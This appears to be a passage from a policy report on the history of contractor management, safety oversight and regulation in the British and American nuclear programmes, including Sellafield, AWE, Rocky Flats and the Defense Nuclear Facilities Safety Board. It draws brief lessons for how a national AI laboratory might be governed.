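By 2024 the early optimism had faded. The National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024) credited the authority with saving about £170 million a year across all its sites by no longer paying contractors' fees or covering certain risks for them. Newer projects were mostly on schedule, but the four left over from 2018 would cost £1.15 billion more than expected, and the target dates for largely emptying three of the oldest waste stores had slipped by 6 to 13 years. The forecast cost of cleaning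 up the site had risen by 18.8% in five years, after inflation, to £136 billion. The auditors could not yet say that the public was getting value for money.

Some of the new problems were unrelated to contractors. In 2021 Sellafield Ltd agreed with the Treasury to cut 2,500 jobs by 2031, without a plan showing that it could do so safely. Staff shortages forced it to shut buildings more often, and in late 2023 it decided to put the site's needs ahead of the cuts. Official approval for the largest projects also took an average of 8.6 months, slightly longer than in 2018.

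The Public Accounts Committee found in June 2025 that Sellafield Ltd had missed most of its annual targets for removing waste (Baker, *Sellafield failing to address ‘intolerable risks’, damning parliamentary report warns*). The committee's chair saw early signs of improvement but warned that they could prove a "false dawn" (World Nuclear News, *UK parliament committee calls for speedier Sellafield clean-up*).

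### The Atomic Weapons Establishment: back to the ministry

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, builds and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads at two sites west of London. Contractors ran it from 1993, and a consortium won a 25-year contract in 1999. By 2020 the American defence company Lockheed Martin held 51% of the consortium, and Serco and Jacobs held the rest. Newbury Today's *Ministry of Defence to manage AWE in government renationalisation* reported that the government owned the sites and had a golden share in the operating company. The government already had more formal power over AWE than most arrangements proposed for AI companies would give it.

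In November 2020 the government gave notice that it would end the contract, and it took full ownership on July 1, 2021. Stephen Lovegrove, then the ministry's most senior civil servant, wrote to the Public Accounts Committee that state ownership would simplify the ministry's relationship with AWE, make it easier to invest in staff and buildings, and give the ministry more direct control over risks (Lovegrove 2020). He credited the contractors with bringing stability and did not accuse them of poor work. The disadvantage he acknowledged was that the ministry would take back the risks the contract had passed to industry.

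Auditors had been more critical of the ministry than of its contractors. In 2020 the National Audit Office examined three nuclear building projects, including a warhead assembly plant at AWE, that were together £1.35 billion over budget. Janes reported that starting work before the requirements or designs were ready had added £647 million, almost half of the overrun, while late or substandard work by contractors had added £87 million, about 6%. The other two projects were at submarine sites, so the figures are better evidence about the ministry's habits than about AWE.

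Public evidence on AWE since 2021 is mostly about its accounts. The auditor qualified the Ministry of Defence's 2024–25 accounts because the ministry lacked adequate records for £6.13 billion of unfinished projects. The National Audit Office's *Spending watchdog issues qualified opinions on Ministry of Defence accounts* linked those projects to AWE. In June 2026 the Public Accounts Committee called the failure "completely unacceptable". UK Defence Journal traced the cause to AWE spending recorded in the wrong category, some of it as early as 2007. The error therefore began under the contractor and survived nearly four years of state ownership. The National Audit Office gave the ministry's 2025–26 accounts a clean opinion.

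None of this shows whether AWE makes warheads better or faster than before. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2026) describes a February inspection under a programme to improve safety leadership and culture, so its inspectors evidently still thought these needed improvement. AWE now has a much harder job, because it must maintain the current warhead while designing a new one, Astraea. The government has committed £15 billion to the warhead programme during this Parliament, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Britain commits £15 billion to sovereign nuclear warhead programme* (2026). It is therefore hard to judge AWE's management by its results, since more money could improve them and harder work could worsen them however well AWE is run.

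State ownership has at least made AWE easier to scrutinise. *No Go for GOCO*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, noted that the Freedom of Information Act would now apply to AWE and that ministers would answer more directly to Parliament for its work. Lovegrove's point about risk also proved correct when, a year after the takeover, the government announced a guarantee for AWE's pension scheme (Quin, 2022).

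### What else changed

With only three sites, and no comparable sites where the government changed nothing, it is hard to separate the effect of a new contractor or owner from the effects of the other changes that came with it.

| Change | What else changed at about the same time |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2006 | Managers from industry; a larger fee; a contract that could last twenty years |
| Los Alamos, 2018 | A smaller fee; shorter terms; a clause on safety culture |
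| Sellafield, 2016 | More realistic budgets; better project controls; closer work with the safety regulator |
| AWE, 2021 | A new warhead to design and a large programme of spending |

Timing also makes it hard to tell whether replacing a contractor helped. Governments usually remove a contractor after a period of poor performance, and performance often recovers without a change of operator. A new operator also inherits its predecessor's badly planned projects and may be blamed for them.

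### Was profit to blame?

Profit does not seem to fully explain the trouble at these sites, because Los Alamos and Sellafield also had problems before private firms arrived and after they left. Los Alamos had its worst safety failures under the for-profit consortium, but it had serious security problems under the university, which earned much less, and accidents have continued under Triad. Sellafield had been badly run for decades before 2008, and its costs have kept rising since the consortium left. At AWE, the ministry did not give profit as a reason for the change.

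Even the larger fees were small compared with what the laboratories spent. The National Academies argued that the increase was unlikely to be the main cause of the financial strain many people blamed on it. Livermore had a similar consortium, a similar fee and the same federal overseer, but it was Los Alamos that packed the drum that burst. Profit may have made Los Alamos less careful, but it can't be a full explanation.

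The case against profit is much stronger on cost. Sellafield's consortium collected £237 million in fees while taking little of the risk, and the authority saved money across its sites when it stopped paying such fees. Governments that pay for management expertise should probably pay much less unless the contractor risks some of its own money.

### Was the government a bad customer?

The alternative explanation, that the state managed every contractor badly, fits more of the evidence because many of the failures were in decisions that only the government could make. The British authority renewed a contract and cancelled it fifteen months later. The defence ministry paid for building work before it knew what it wanted. NNSA rewarded contractors with contract extensions without waiting to learn whether the extensions worked.

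The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House energy committee blamed the Energy Department for the drum as well. They said that its new approach to overseeing contractors, which relied more on the contractors' own checks, was "not ready for prime time". In the same statement, which appeared in an article republished by the Los Alamos Study Group, they also blamed the department for a 2012 break-in at a Tennessee uranium plant run by other contractors. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that cost and schedule overruns had grown since 2023 across NNSA's major construction projects, which several contractors manage.

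Los Alamos was also at fault, despite the bad oversight. It broke its own waste permit when it treated the salts in the drum, and Washington had not told it to use cat litter. Livermore had the same customer and avoided that mistake. The evidence is most consistent with weak oversight letting a contractor's local errors continue until one became very expensive.

If the government is part of the problem, taking over a laboratory will not solve it. Sellafield Ltd no longer has a contractor's fee, but it still faces the Treasury's job cuts and slow approvals. RUSI similarly argued that, at AWE, the ministry would have to change as much as the company did. A government that could not judge an AI contractor's safety claims would not gain that ability by hiring the contractor's researchers.

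The British cases offer a useful model for making a contractor replaceable. Sellafield Ltd and AWE plc employed the staff, and the consortia only owned those companies, so the government could change the owner without rehiring thousands of people. A national AI laboratory could have the same structure, with a separate company employing the researchers and a contract that the government could end cheaply. This would be harder if the researchers were on loan from OpenAI or Anthropic and expected to return. Even if they worked only for the laboratory, rival companies would be eager to hire them, whereas far fewer employers compete for nuclear waste specialists.

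## Safety when the agency that sets the goals also checks the work

Replacing a contractor leaves the government's own officials in place. From 1947 until January 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both set targets for contractors in the American nuclear programme and judged whether their work was safe. Its successors kept both roles at the weapons plants.

### Three jobs in one agency

The AEC began mainly as a weapons agency. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies, partly because officials feared that the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first. The AEC then had to keep making weapons, promote commercial reactors and protect the public from those reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, concludes that these jobs proved incompatible in a single agency.

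Promoters of nuclear power had a reason to care about safety, because one bad accident could have ruined the industry. But they also feared that too many rules would harm it. In 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby warned that nuclear power could be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

An early test came in 1956, when a group of utilities wanted to build a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of part-time outside experts, wanted more experimental evidence first. The AEC issued the construction permit anyway. Three labour unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In October 1966 two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies partly melted after pieces of metal, installed to limit the damage from a meltdown, broke loose and blocked the coolant. The accident did not seriously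 threaten the public.

### The emergency cooling dispute

A reactor's fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. Until the mid-1960s, the AEC relied on the thick containment building to hold the radioactivity even if that system failed. Manufacturers then began selling reactors of up to 1,000 megawatts, although operators had run none larger than about 200 megawatts. Experts realised that the melted core of such a large reactor might break through the building, so public safety depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a real accident.

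In *Containing the Atom* (1992), J. Samuel Walker, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, used internal records to reconstruct what followed. In 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up a task force with six members from industry and five from institutions that the AEC funded. Its chairman, William Ergen, warned that this membership might make the report "too optimistic." In the report, the task force expressed confidence in emergency cooling but admitted that containment might fail without it. The AEC published the report in October 1967 with a press release that did not mention any findings.

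The AEC's licensing staff wanted safety experiments but had no research budget. Milton Shaw's reactor development division controlled the money and was also building the breeder reactor. When funds became tight, Shaw moved money to breeder research, with the commissioners' support. Safety research on ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Over roughly the same period, the licensing staff grew by half while their caseload grew about sevenfold.

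In the main experiment, researchers would deliberately break a coolant pipe in a small reactor in Idaho. In 1967 they expected to run the first nuclear tests in 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC expected the main tests no earlier than late 1974. Walker attributes much of the delay to poor management by the contractor, Phillips Petroleum. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024) puts more of the blame on Shaw, who stopped the work to redesign it and set standards so high that suppliers refused to bid for one of the pumps. Shaw had trained under Admiral Hyman Rickover in the navy's reactor programme, which was famous for such standards. The scientists in Idaho didn't see why a short experiment in a remote desert should meet them.

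In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small preliminary tests with an electrically heated model reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency cooling water out of the core, and about 90% of it ran out through a broken pipe. The tests proved that the AEC's methods of predicting an accident had missed something important. They did not prove that a real system would fail, because the model's core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor, and it had one cooling loop, while commercial plants had two to four.

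Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, asked a group under Stephen Hanauer to investigate, and wanted no public discussion until it reported. Hanauer soon learned that eight of the twelve researchers on the supporting tests were about to lose their jobs. The laboratory had taken the model apart, and there was no money to reassemble it. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" A colleague from Shaw's division mentioned new experiments at Oak Ridge, in which the metal around the fuel swelled more than expected and became brittle at lower temperatures than the manufacturers claimed.

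The AEC did not tell even its congressional oversight committee about the tests until two members heard about them on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* published the story on May 26, 1971. On June 19, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued interim rules that capped the temperature of the fuel's metal casing in an accident at 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit. Some plants would have to cut power by 2% to 8%. Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. It had more than fifty plant applications under review, congressional hearings were about to start, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder.

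The rules did not settle the matter. In December 1971 the AEC's own licensing board for the Indian Point II plant, near New York City, said it still lacked the information to grant a licence. The AEC then held public hearings from January 1972 to July 1973. Ford and Kendall (1974) pointed out in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* that AEC employees made up the hearing board. Their organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, gave technical help to sixty citizens' groups that challenged the rules. Ford and Kendall still called the hearings a watershed, because outsiders had never before been able to examine in public how the AEC made safety policy.

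The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who had pressed for more research since 1966, did not testify. In a letter to the AEC's chairman, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), the committee insisted on giving advice only in written consensus reports. This was a reasonable way to protect its authority, but it meant that nobody could question its members about their doubts. In Idaho, scientists were so nervous about talking to a reporter from *Science* that they met him secretly at night on a back street.

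The final rules, issued in December 1973, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees. Critics had called the earlier limit too high, and researchers at Oak Ridge had privately worried about it too. But in 1975 a federal appeals court rejected a petition to close twenty plants or reduce their power, and accepted that the law requires "reasonable assurance" of safety, not a guarantee (Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975)).

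The AEC's technical confidence proved largely justified. A year-long review by physicists found no reason for "substantial short-range concern" about accidents, according to F.A.S. Public Interest Report's *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (1975). In December 1978, researchers broke a pipe in the Idaho reactor while it was running on nuclear fuel. The emergency system worked, and the fuel stayed cooler than the computer models had predicted. By then the NRC was in charge of the test, Time reported. The AEC had issued 38 construction permits for large reactors between 1963 and 1969, before this evidence existed, and had cut the research that would have provided it sooner.

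### The split of 1974

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how the act split the AEC in two. The NRC took over regulating civilian nuclear power. The Energy Research and Development Administration took the research programmes and the weapons plants, and became part of the new Energy Department in 1977.

By 1974 both critics and the industry supported the split, according to NRC's *History*. Critics wanted a tougher regulator, and the industry needed one the public would believe. Chet Holifield, one of nuclear power's strongest supporters in Congress, sponsored the bill in the House (White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974)). He had once said of dissenting scientists that "they'd better work with us", according to The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up*.

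The NRC did not oversee the weapons plants because Congress kept the AEC's existing division of work. The AEC's regulatory staff had licensed private companies, while other AEC officials supervised the weapons plants without any licence. Congress moved the licensing staff to the NRC, which describes its job as covering only civilian activities. The public argument had been about power stations, and open hearings on warhead production would have been hard to reconcile with military secrecy.

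The same gap could easily appear in AI. Congress might create a strong regulator for commercial models and then set up a national project in the Energy Department or the Pentagon. The regulator might have no power over the most capable system in the country unless the law expressly covered the national project too.

### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant stood about sixteen miles north-west of Denver. From 1952 its workers shaped plutonium into the cores, or triggers, of nuclear warheads. Dow Chemical ran it until 1975 and Rockwell International until the end of 1989. For much of the Cold War the plant was the only large source of these cores, so a shutdown would have stopped production of new warheads.

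Plutonium can catch fire by itself in air. On September 11, 1957, some ignited in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle dangerous material through built-in gloves. The fire spread to the filters that kept plutonium dust inside the building and destroyed many of them. The monitors in the exhaust stack were not working during the fire, so estimates of how much plutonium escaped vary widely. Officials told the public about the fire but played down the contamination.

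A bigger fire broke out in a different building on May 11, 1969. Plutonium ignited again, and the flames spread through flammable shielding meant to protect workers from radiation. Firefighters put the fire out before it broke through the roof. It was one of the most expensive industrial accidents in American history up to that time, and cleaning the building took about two years.

The second fire led outsiders to start checking for contamination themselves. Edward Martell, a chemist at a research centre in nearby Boulder, took soil samples and found plutonium east of the plant. Officials accepted the measurements but said that most of the plutonium came from drums of contaminated oil that had leaked outdoors for years. This was largely true, but the neighbours had not known about the leaks. In 1973 the state health department found tritium in water that supplied the town of Broomfield. Officials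 at first denied that the plant was responsible.

Colorado could test soil and water outside the Rocky Flats fence, but it had no authority over the plutonium inside, and security rules limited what its inspectors could see. The Energy Department also argued that the 1976 federal law on hazardous waste did not apply to its weapons plants. A federal court in Tennessee rejected that argument in 1984, in a case about another plant. In 1986, the department agreed with Colorado and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on a plan to bring Rocky Flats within the law. An internal department memo from the same year described some of the plant's waste facilities as plainly illegal.

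Meanwhile, the department was giving Rockwell high grades. The company received $26.8 million in award fees for the 1986 to 1988 financial years, according to GAO's *DOE's Award Fees at Rocky Flats Do Not Adequately Reflect Environmental, Safety* (1989). GAO calculated that this was about 84% of the maximum. Serious safety and environmental problems therefore cost Rockwell at most about $5 million over three years. Officials had played down those problems and given more weight to production, and headquarters did not review or approve the grades.

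Rocky Flats was not unusual. Five of the six contractors in GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1989) had overall ratings of very good or excellent. Two House subcommittee chairmen also asked GAO to find out whether federal agencies were weakening the incentive to obey waste law by paying their contractors' penalties.

### The raid and the settlement

On June 6, 1989, more than seventy agents from the FBI and the EPA arrived at Rocky Flats with a search warrant. They had arranged entry by requesting a meeting about a possible threat from environmental extremists. The most dramatic allegation in the warrant application was that Rockwell had secretly burned hazardous waste at night in an incinerator that was supposed to be shut.

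Later that month Energy Secretary James Watkins acknowledged that people in the weapons programme had long treated production and a safe environment as incompatible. He ordered that at least 51% of award fees depend on safety and environmental performance. Rockwell sued the government in September, arguing that it could not fulfil its contract without breaking waste law, and the department announced that EG&G would replace it. Plutonium work stopped before the end of the year. According to GAO's *Cleanup and Closure of Rocky Flats*, the plant never made another trigger.

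In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes, five of them felonies, and agreed to pay $18.5 million. The fine was then one of the largest for an environmental crime in the United States, but it was $8.3 million less than the company's award fees for 1986 to 1988. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

A grand jury of Colorado citizens heard evidence for more than two years and wanted to indict several Rockwell and Energy Department employees, but the US attorney, Michael Norton, refused to sign the charges. The jurors then wrote their own report. Federal District Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) accused the department of keeping independent authorities out of the plant and wrote that Rockwell "controlled DOE through the flow of information concerning environmental conditions". The judge refused to publish the report, but a Denver weekly printed a leaked version that September,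 and the court released an edited text in January 1993.

Norton argued that the evidence would not support convicting individuals. Plant managers would have been difficult to convict for practices that their government supervisors had accepted for years. A House subcommittee thought the prosecutors had given up too much. The grand jury's report is weaker evidence than a verdict, because a grand jury hears mainly the prosecution's evidence and the people it accuses cannot cross-examine witnesses. But the jurors had seen far more of the evidence than any outside critic of the settlement.

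| Claim | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|
| Rockwell stored hazardous waste illegally and polluted local streams | Proved by its guilty plea |
| Rockwell collected award fees while hiding a waste problem | A civil jury found this in 1999 for an 18-month period in 1987 and 1988 |
| Officials gave production more weight than safety in the grades | Found by GAO in 1989 |
| Rockwell secretly burned waste at night | Alleged in 1989; prosecutors later dropped it |
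| Rockwell and department employees committed crimes | The grand jury's view; no court tried it |
| Plutonium from the plant made neighbours ill | Not proved; studies for the state estimated small added cancer risks |

The 1999 case is the best evidence that the fee rewarded concealment. It concerned pond sludge that Rockwell mixed with cement to make solid blocks, many of which stayed soft and leaked. The jury put the government's loss at about $1.4 million, and the law set damages at three times that amount.

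### Why nobody stopped the work

Rockwell's managers knew most about the waste because their staff handled it. They could have slowed production, but their fee depended more on output. The department's local office set the production goals and also graded Rockwell's performance, so a long shutdown for safety would have counted against the office's programme. Headquarters could overrule both. The 1986 memo shows that the department knew about the illegal facilities, and it could stop the plant when it wanted to, as it did in 1989.

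Colorado and the EPA had clear legal power over the chemical waste from the mid-1980s but relied heavily on the plant for information. The NRC had no role. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise the department on its weapons plants, but the board had not started work when the FBI arrived. The people living nearby knew the least about the work, though they had the strongest reason to want it stopped.

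Better grading rules alone did not end the problem. In 1989, GAO recommended that headquarters approve all award fees. Less than three years later, members of Congress from Colorado asked for another investigation. GAO's *Increased Rating Results in Award Fee to Rocky Flats Contractor* (1992) described how a higher rating had earned the plant's new operator a fee.

### The officials' defence

The people who built Rocky Flats in 1951 had good reasons to hurry. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb two years earlier, and American troops were fighting in Korea. A long safety review could have seemed more dangerous than going without one. The case for haste is much weaker for the 1980s, when the United States had more than 20,000 warheads and a court had ruled that waste law applied to the weapons plants.

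Rockwell was also right that it had few legal places to put its waste. Idaho, which had stored waste from Rocky Flats for decades, refused new shipments in 1988, and the repository in New Mexico did not open until 1999. The department could have solved this by slowing production until there was somewhere for the waste to go, but a contractor could not easily have made that decision alone.

Officials could also argue, mostly correctly, that only people inside the programme understood the technology. But the cooling dispute suggests that an agency can have expert staff and still handle their doubts badly. Hanauer and the researchers in Idaho and at Oak Ridge who found the problems all worked for the AEC or its contractors, but they lacked a secure budget and the freedom to publish bad news. The NRC began with many of the AEC's regulatory staff, so separating the two jobs did not require a new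 supply of experts.

Safety evaluators in a national AI project would be more useful if they controlled their own computing budget, because managers of a training run that was behind schedule could not then cut safety tests to free up computing power.

### What the cleanup costs

Contractors finished cleaning up Rocky Flats in October 2005, more than a year before the target date, at a cost of about $7 billion. GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006) examined why the work finished early. It did so partly because the government accepted some contamination deep in the soil and turned most of the site into a wildlife refuge. Even a well-run plutonium plant would have been expensive to dismantle, so only part of the $7 billion reflects bad management.

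People who lived nearby sued Dow and Rockwell in 1990 over damage to their property, but the case did not settle until 2016, for $375 million. The government had indemnified both companies, so taxpayers were likely to bear that cost too.

Cleaning up the rest of the nuclear complex will cost far more. In the early 2020s the Energy Department's accounts listed more than $500 billion in future environmental costs, about $400 billion of it for the office that cleans up former weapons and research sites. That office's expected costs more than doubled between 2011 and 2018, even though it was spending about $6 billion a year on cleanup. In 2025 the department estimated that finishing Hanford alone would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. The two estimates use different methods and should not be added together, but the wide Hanford range suggests that the government still does not know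 how much it will cost to clean up after its wartime and Cold War production.

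## Safety under outside inspectors and expert owners

The American government has tried three remedies for the kind of conflict of interest that did damage at Rocky Flats. At the weapons plants, an outside board advises the energy secretary. At the reactors of the state-owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can refuse permission to operate. Naval Reactors, the office that owns the navy's reactor programme, needs no licence for its reactors but employs enough engineers to check its contractors itself.

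| | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | NRC, at TVA's reactors | Naval Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Recommend, investigate, hold hearings, demand reports | License, inspect, fine, shut down | Everything an owner can order |
| Staff | About 110 | Between two and three thousand, for all civilian nuclear work | Several hundred, plus representatives at contractors' sites |
| Access | A legal right, with no penalty if the department refuses | Inspectors based at every plant; a refusal puts the licence at risk | Its own sites and data |

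### A board that advises

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988. Offenhauer (2009), in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, recounts the argument over the board's powers. Most lawmakers agreed that the weapons plants needed outside scrutiny, but many feared that a full regulator would hold up production in the name of safety, an outcome they called "unilateral disarmament".

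The board can subpoena documents, hold public hearings and send the energy secretary formal recommendations. It cannot fine anyone or stop any work. The secretary may reject a recommendation but has to publish the reasons and report them to Congress. If the secretary accepts one, the department has to write a plan for carrying it out.

About two-thirds of the board's staff are technical, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), and they cover roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors at five of the sites write weekly reports.

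For twenty years these powers seemed to be enough. Offenhauer found that energy secretaries had accepted every formal recommendation. The board commissioned that history, and accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out, but the record is still impressive for a body that could not compel anyone. Later secretaries were less willing, and one rejected a 2019 recommendation about the tritium plant at Savannah River, South Carolina.

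Recommendation 95-2, from October 1995, probably changed practice more than any other. The board wanted the department to make safety part of planning each job instead of a separate set of rules. Contractors would define the work, analyse its hazards, put controls in place, do the work within those controls and learn from the result. The department adopted the idea, called it integrated safety management and wrote it into its operating contracts.

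According to the timeline in DNFSB's *Safety Management* (1995), the department delivered a plan within about six months, but the board did not close the matter until November 2006. That January, DNFSB (2006) was still discussing weaknesses in how the weapons plants and laboratories applied the system. Los Alamos was supposed to be following the system in 2013, when it had to halt most of its plutonium work. The recommendation clearly changed the contracts, but the extent of its effect on the work is harder to show.

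### The 2018 order

In April 2017 the directors of the national laboratories complained that the board had become the de facto regulator of all the department's operations, including some that had nothing to do with weapons. The complaint had some basis. According to the department's own manual, the board could reject the department's plans, but the law gave the board no such power.

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which did much more than correct the manual. GAO's *DOE and the Safety Board Should Collaborate to Develop a Written Agreement* (2020) compared the order with the law, which entitled the board to whatever access "the Board considers necessary". The order left out those words, so the department would decide what was necessary. The order also let officials withhold drafts and internal discussions, exempted lower-hazard buildings from the board's oversight, and defined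 the public as people beyond the site boundary, which excluded workers.

At Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, the board's staff had sat in on the deliberations of explosive-safety reviews since the 1990s. Officials began turning the staff away in 2018.

The department said the order only instructed its own employees and did not hinder the board. GAO disagreed. Congress had already amended the law in December 2019 to add worker safety to the board's mission, require "prompt and unfettered" access and limit the secretary's grounds for refusing it. The amendment also barred the board from publishing the department's internal deliberations, a rule that makes sense only if the board may see them. The department replaced the order in June 2020 and signed an agreement with the board in February 2022.

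The same law made it harder to keep the board's seats filled. Reviewers in 2018 had blamed feuding among the members for much of the agency's poor performance, and its staff satisfaction score had fallen to about 39 out of 100. To bring in new people, Congress stopped members from staying on after their terms expired, except to preserve a quorum. The staff's score recovered to 70 by 2024, but few new members joined. Confirming a nominee can take more than a year, and each five-year term starts when the previous one ends, so the newest member had lost nearly two years of the term before being sworn in.

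### A board with one member

The board needs three members for a quorum and has not had its full five since 2017. It fell to two in January 2025. When the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left that October, Patricia Lee became the only member. Her term ends in October 2027 (Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025)).

Without a quorum, the board cannot hold hearings or issue formal recommendations, which are the main power Congress gave it. GAO explained that after a year without one, the board can essentially offer only non-binding advice, and that year ran out at the end of January 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) reports that in November the White House had still not nominated enough people to fill the seats.

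The board's staff can still inspect, and they have been useful. When federal funding lapsed in the autumn of 2025, the department sent home most of the federal employees who oversee the weapons laboratories and plants, while contractors continued nuclear operations. DNFSB (2026) told the energy secretary the following April that the board's staff had kept watching the contractors.

But the staff now have less access. In its July 2025 report to Congress, DNFSB (2025) listed no refusals. A year later, DNFSB (2026) listed eight and described the board's access problems as the most significant in its history. The board could not complete a review of the electrical testers that help protect warheads at Pantex from stray current during assembly and dismantling. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board could not get unredacted reports, schedules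 of highly hazardous work or operational databases at the Nevada nuclear site.

The department gave its side in a March 2026 memo to its field offices, which DNFSB (2026) attached to a letter of complaint. In it, two senior officials argued that the board only advises, that its staff had sometimes asked for things outside its remit, and that the department must protect its internal deliberations. They told field offices to refer doubtful requests to headquarters before handing anything over. One of the two, Greg Sosson, later gave a presentation that quoted the law's description of the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of these plants (Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*).

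The officials are right that the board cannot give orders and that many buildings on the department's land are outside its remit. Their case for withholding drafts is much weaker, because Congress settled that question in 2019. The drafts also mattered more than usual because in August 2026 the department revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four others under a programme called Project Velocity. The department described this as a shift from following procedures to accountability for results. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators asked the department's inspector general in November to examine whether the changes weakened safety and how much contractors had influenced them.

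The board cannot give orders, so it depends on publicity, and it has lost some of that too. In July it suspended many of its routine public reports on the sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026).

### A regulator that kept state-owned reactors shut

In early 1985 TVA had five licensed reactors, three at Browns Ferry in Alabama and two at Sequoyah in Tennessee. By the end of August none was running. Browns Ferry had a long history of poor management, and in 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle had started a serious fire there. At Sequoyah, TVA could not prove that electrical equipment would survive the heat and steam of an accident.

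TVA shut down the reactors itself, but it could not decide alone when to restart them. In September 1985 the NRC told it to explain, under oath, how it would correct its management problems. TVA had to put one manager in charge of nuclear work that several divisions had shared. It also had to check the plants against their designs, show that safety equipment would work and investigate thousands of employee concerns. The NRC set up a special office to follow the work and inspected each reactor before it restarted.

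TVA brought in Steven White, a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, to run the recovery for about $355,000 a year. Federal law capped the pay of TVA's own managers at roughly a fifth of that, so TVA hired him through an engineering company.

Both Sequoyah reactors restarted in 1988. At Browns Ferry, Unit 2 restarted in 1991, Unit 3 in 1995, and Unit 1 in 2007.

The NRC kept these reactors shut for years while TVA paid for the repairs. This is good evidence that one federal body can be strict with another, despite the general leniency that Konisky and Teodoro found. TVA's coal plants and dams made it easier to be strict, because few customers were at risk of losing their electricity. The NRC later felt unable to act against USEC, which the country could not replace. At TVA, the NRC's power to keep reactors closed worked better than its earlier inspections, since it had licensed the plants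 the whole time their problems were building up.

A more recent case shows why a fine may have little effect on a large state company. In November 2015 operators at TVA's Watts Bar plant in Tennessee heated up a reactor despite doubts about the condition of its cooling systems, and lost control of the water level in a vessel that regulates pressure. The NRC concluded that staff had broken procedures and that TVA had given it inaccurate information afterwards. In November 2020 the NRC proposed a fine of $903,471. The fine, which TVA's customers would ultimately pay, was less than an hour of the company's revenue, then about $10 billion a year.

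The NRC had responded faster to the underlying problem. In a public letter in March 2016, it warned TVA that operators at Watts Bar did not feel free to raise safety concerns, and required a plan to fix this. Such a letter is probably more worrying than a fine to a company that needs its regulator's permission to operate.

The president appoints the leaders of both the NRC and the TVA, which limits how independent the regulator can be. In 2025 Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner and several TVA directors. That August, House Democrats cited reports that an official on loan from the Energy Department had told the NRC to "rubber stamp" reactor projects for that department and the Pentagon (Nuclear News' *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025)). These allegations came from the opposing party and were based partly on press reports, but any outside regulator of a presidential priority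 would face the risk they describe.

### Why the Energy Department declined a regulator

In 1995 an advisory committee recommended outside regulation of nuclear safety at nearly all of the Energy Department's sites. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary endorsed the idea the following year. Her successor, Federico Peña, chose to test it first, and in November 1997 the department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed on a series of trials.

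They completed three, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, at a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and at a storage pool for used reactor fuel at Savannah River. NRC staff visited the sites, compared their practices with the NRC's rules and worked out what a licence would require, but the NRC did not regulate the sites during this work. The staff concluded that the NRC could regulate such facilities with few physical changes and at modest cost.

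The department drew the opposite conclusion from the same trials. In 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson decided not to ask Congress for outside regulation, because he thought the costs and complications outweighed the likely gain in safety. It was unclear, for instance, whether the department or its contractor should hold the licence. If the department held it, the NRC would be enforcing rules against another part of the government. If the contractor held it, the government might have to transfer the licence whenever it changed contractors.

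These difficulties were real, but the government had already overcome similar ones. In March 1997 the NRC took over safety regulation at the two enrichment plants that USEC operated. The department and its predecessors had supervised those plants since the 1950s. The department's estimate of the costs also deserves some suspicion, because the department was deciding whether to give up some of its own authority.

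The trials can't show whether outside regulation would have made anyone safer, because nobody had to obey the inspectors. They also covered relatively simple facilities, and none was a working weapons plant.

### Fines on contractors

The department could already punish its contractors itself. In 1988, Congress required it to indemnify its nuclear contractors and allowed it to fine them for breaking nuclear safety rules. The original limit was $100,000 a day for each violation, and the government has since raised it for inflation.

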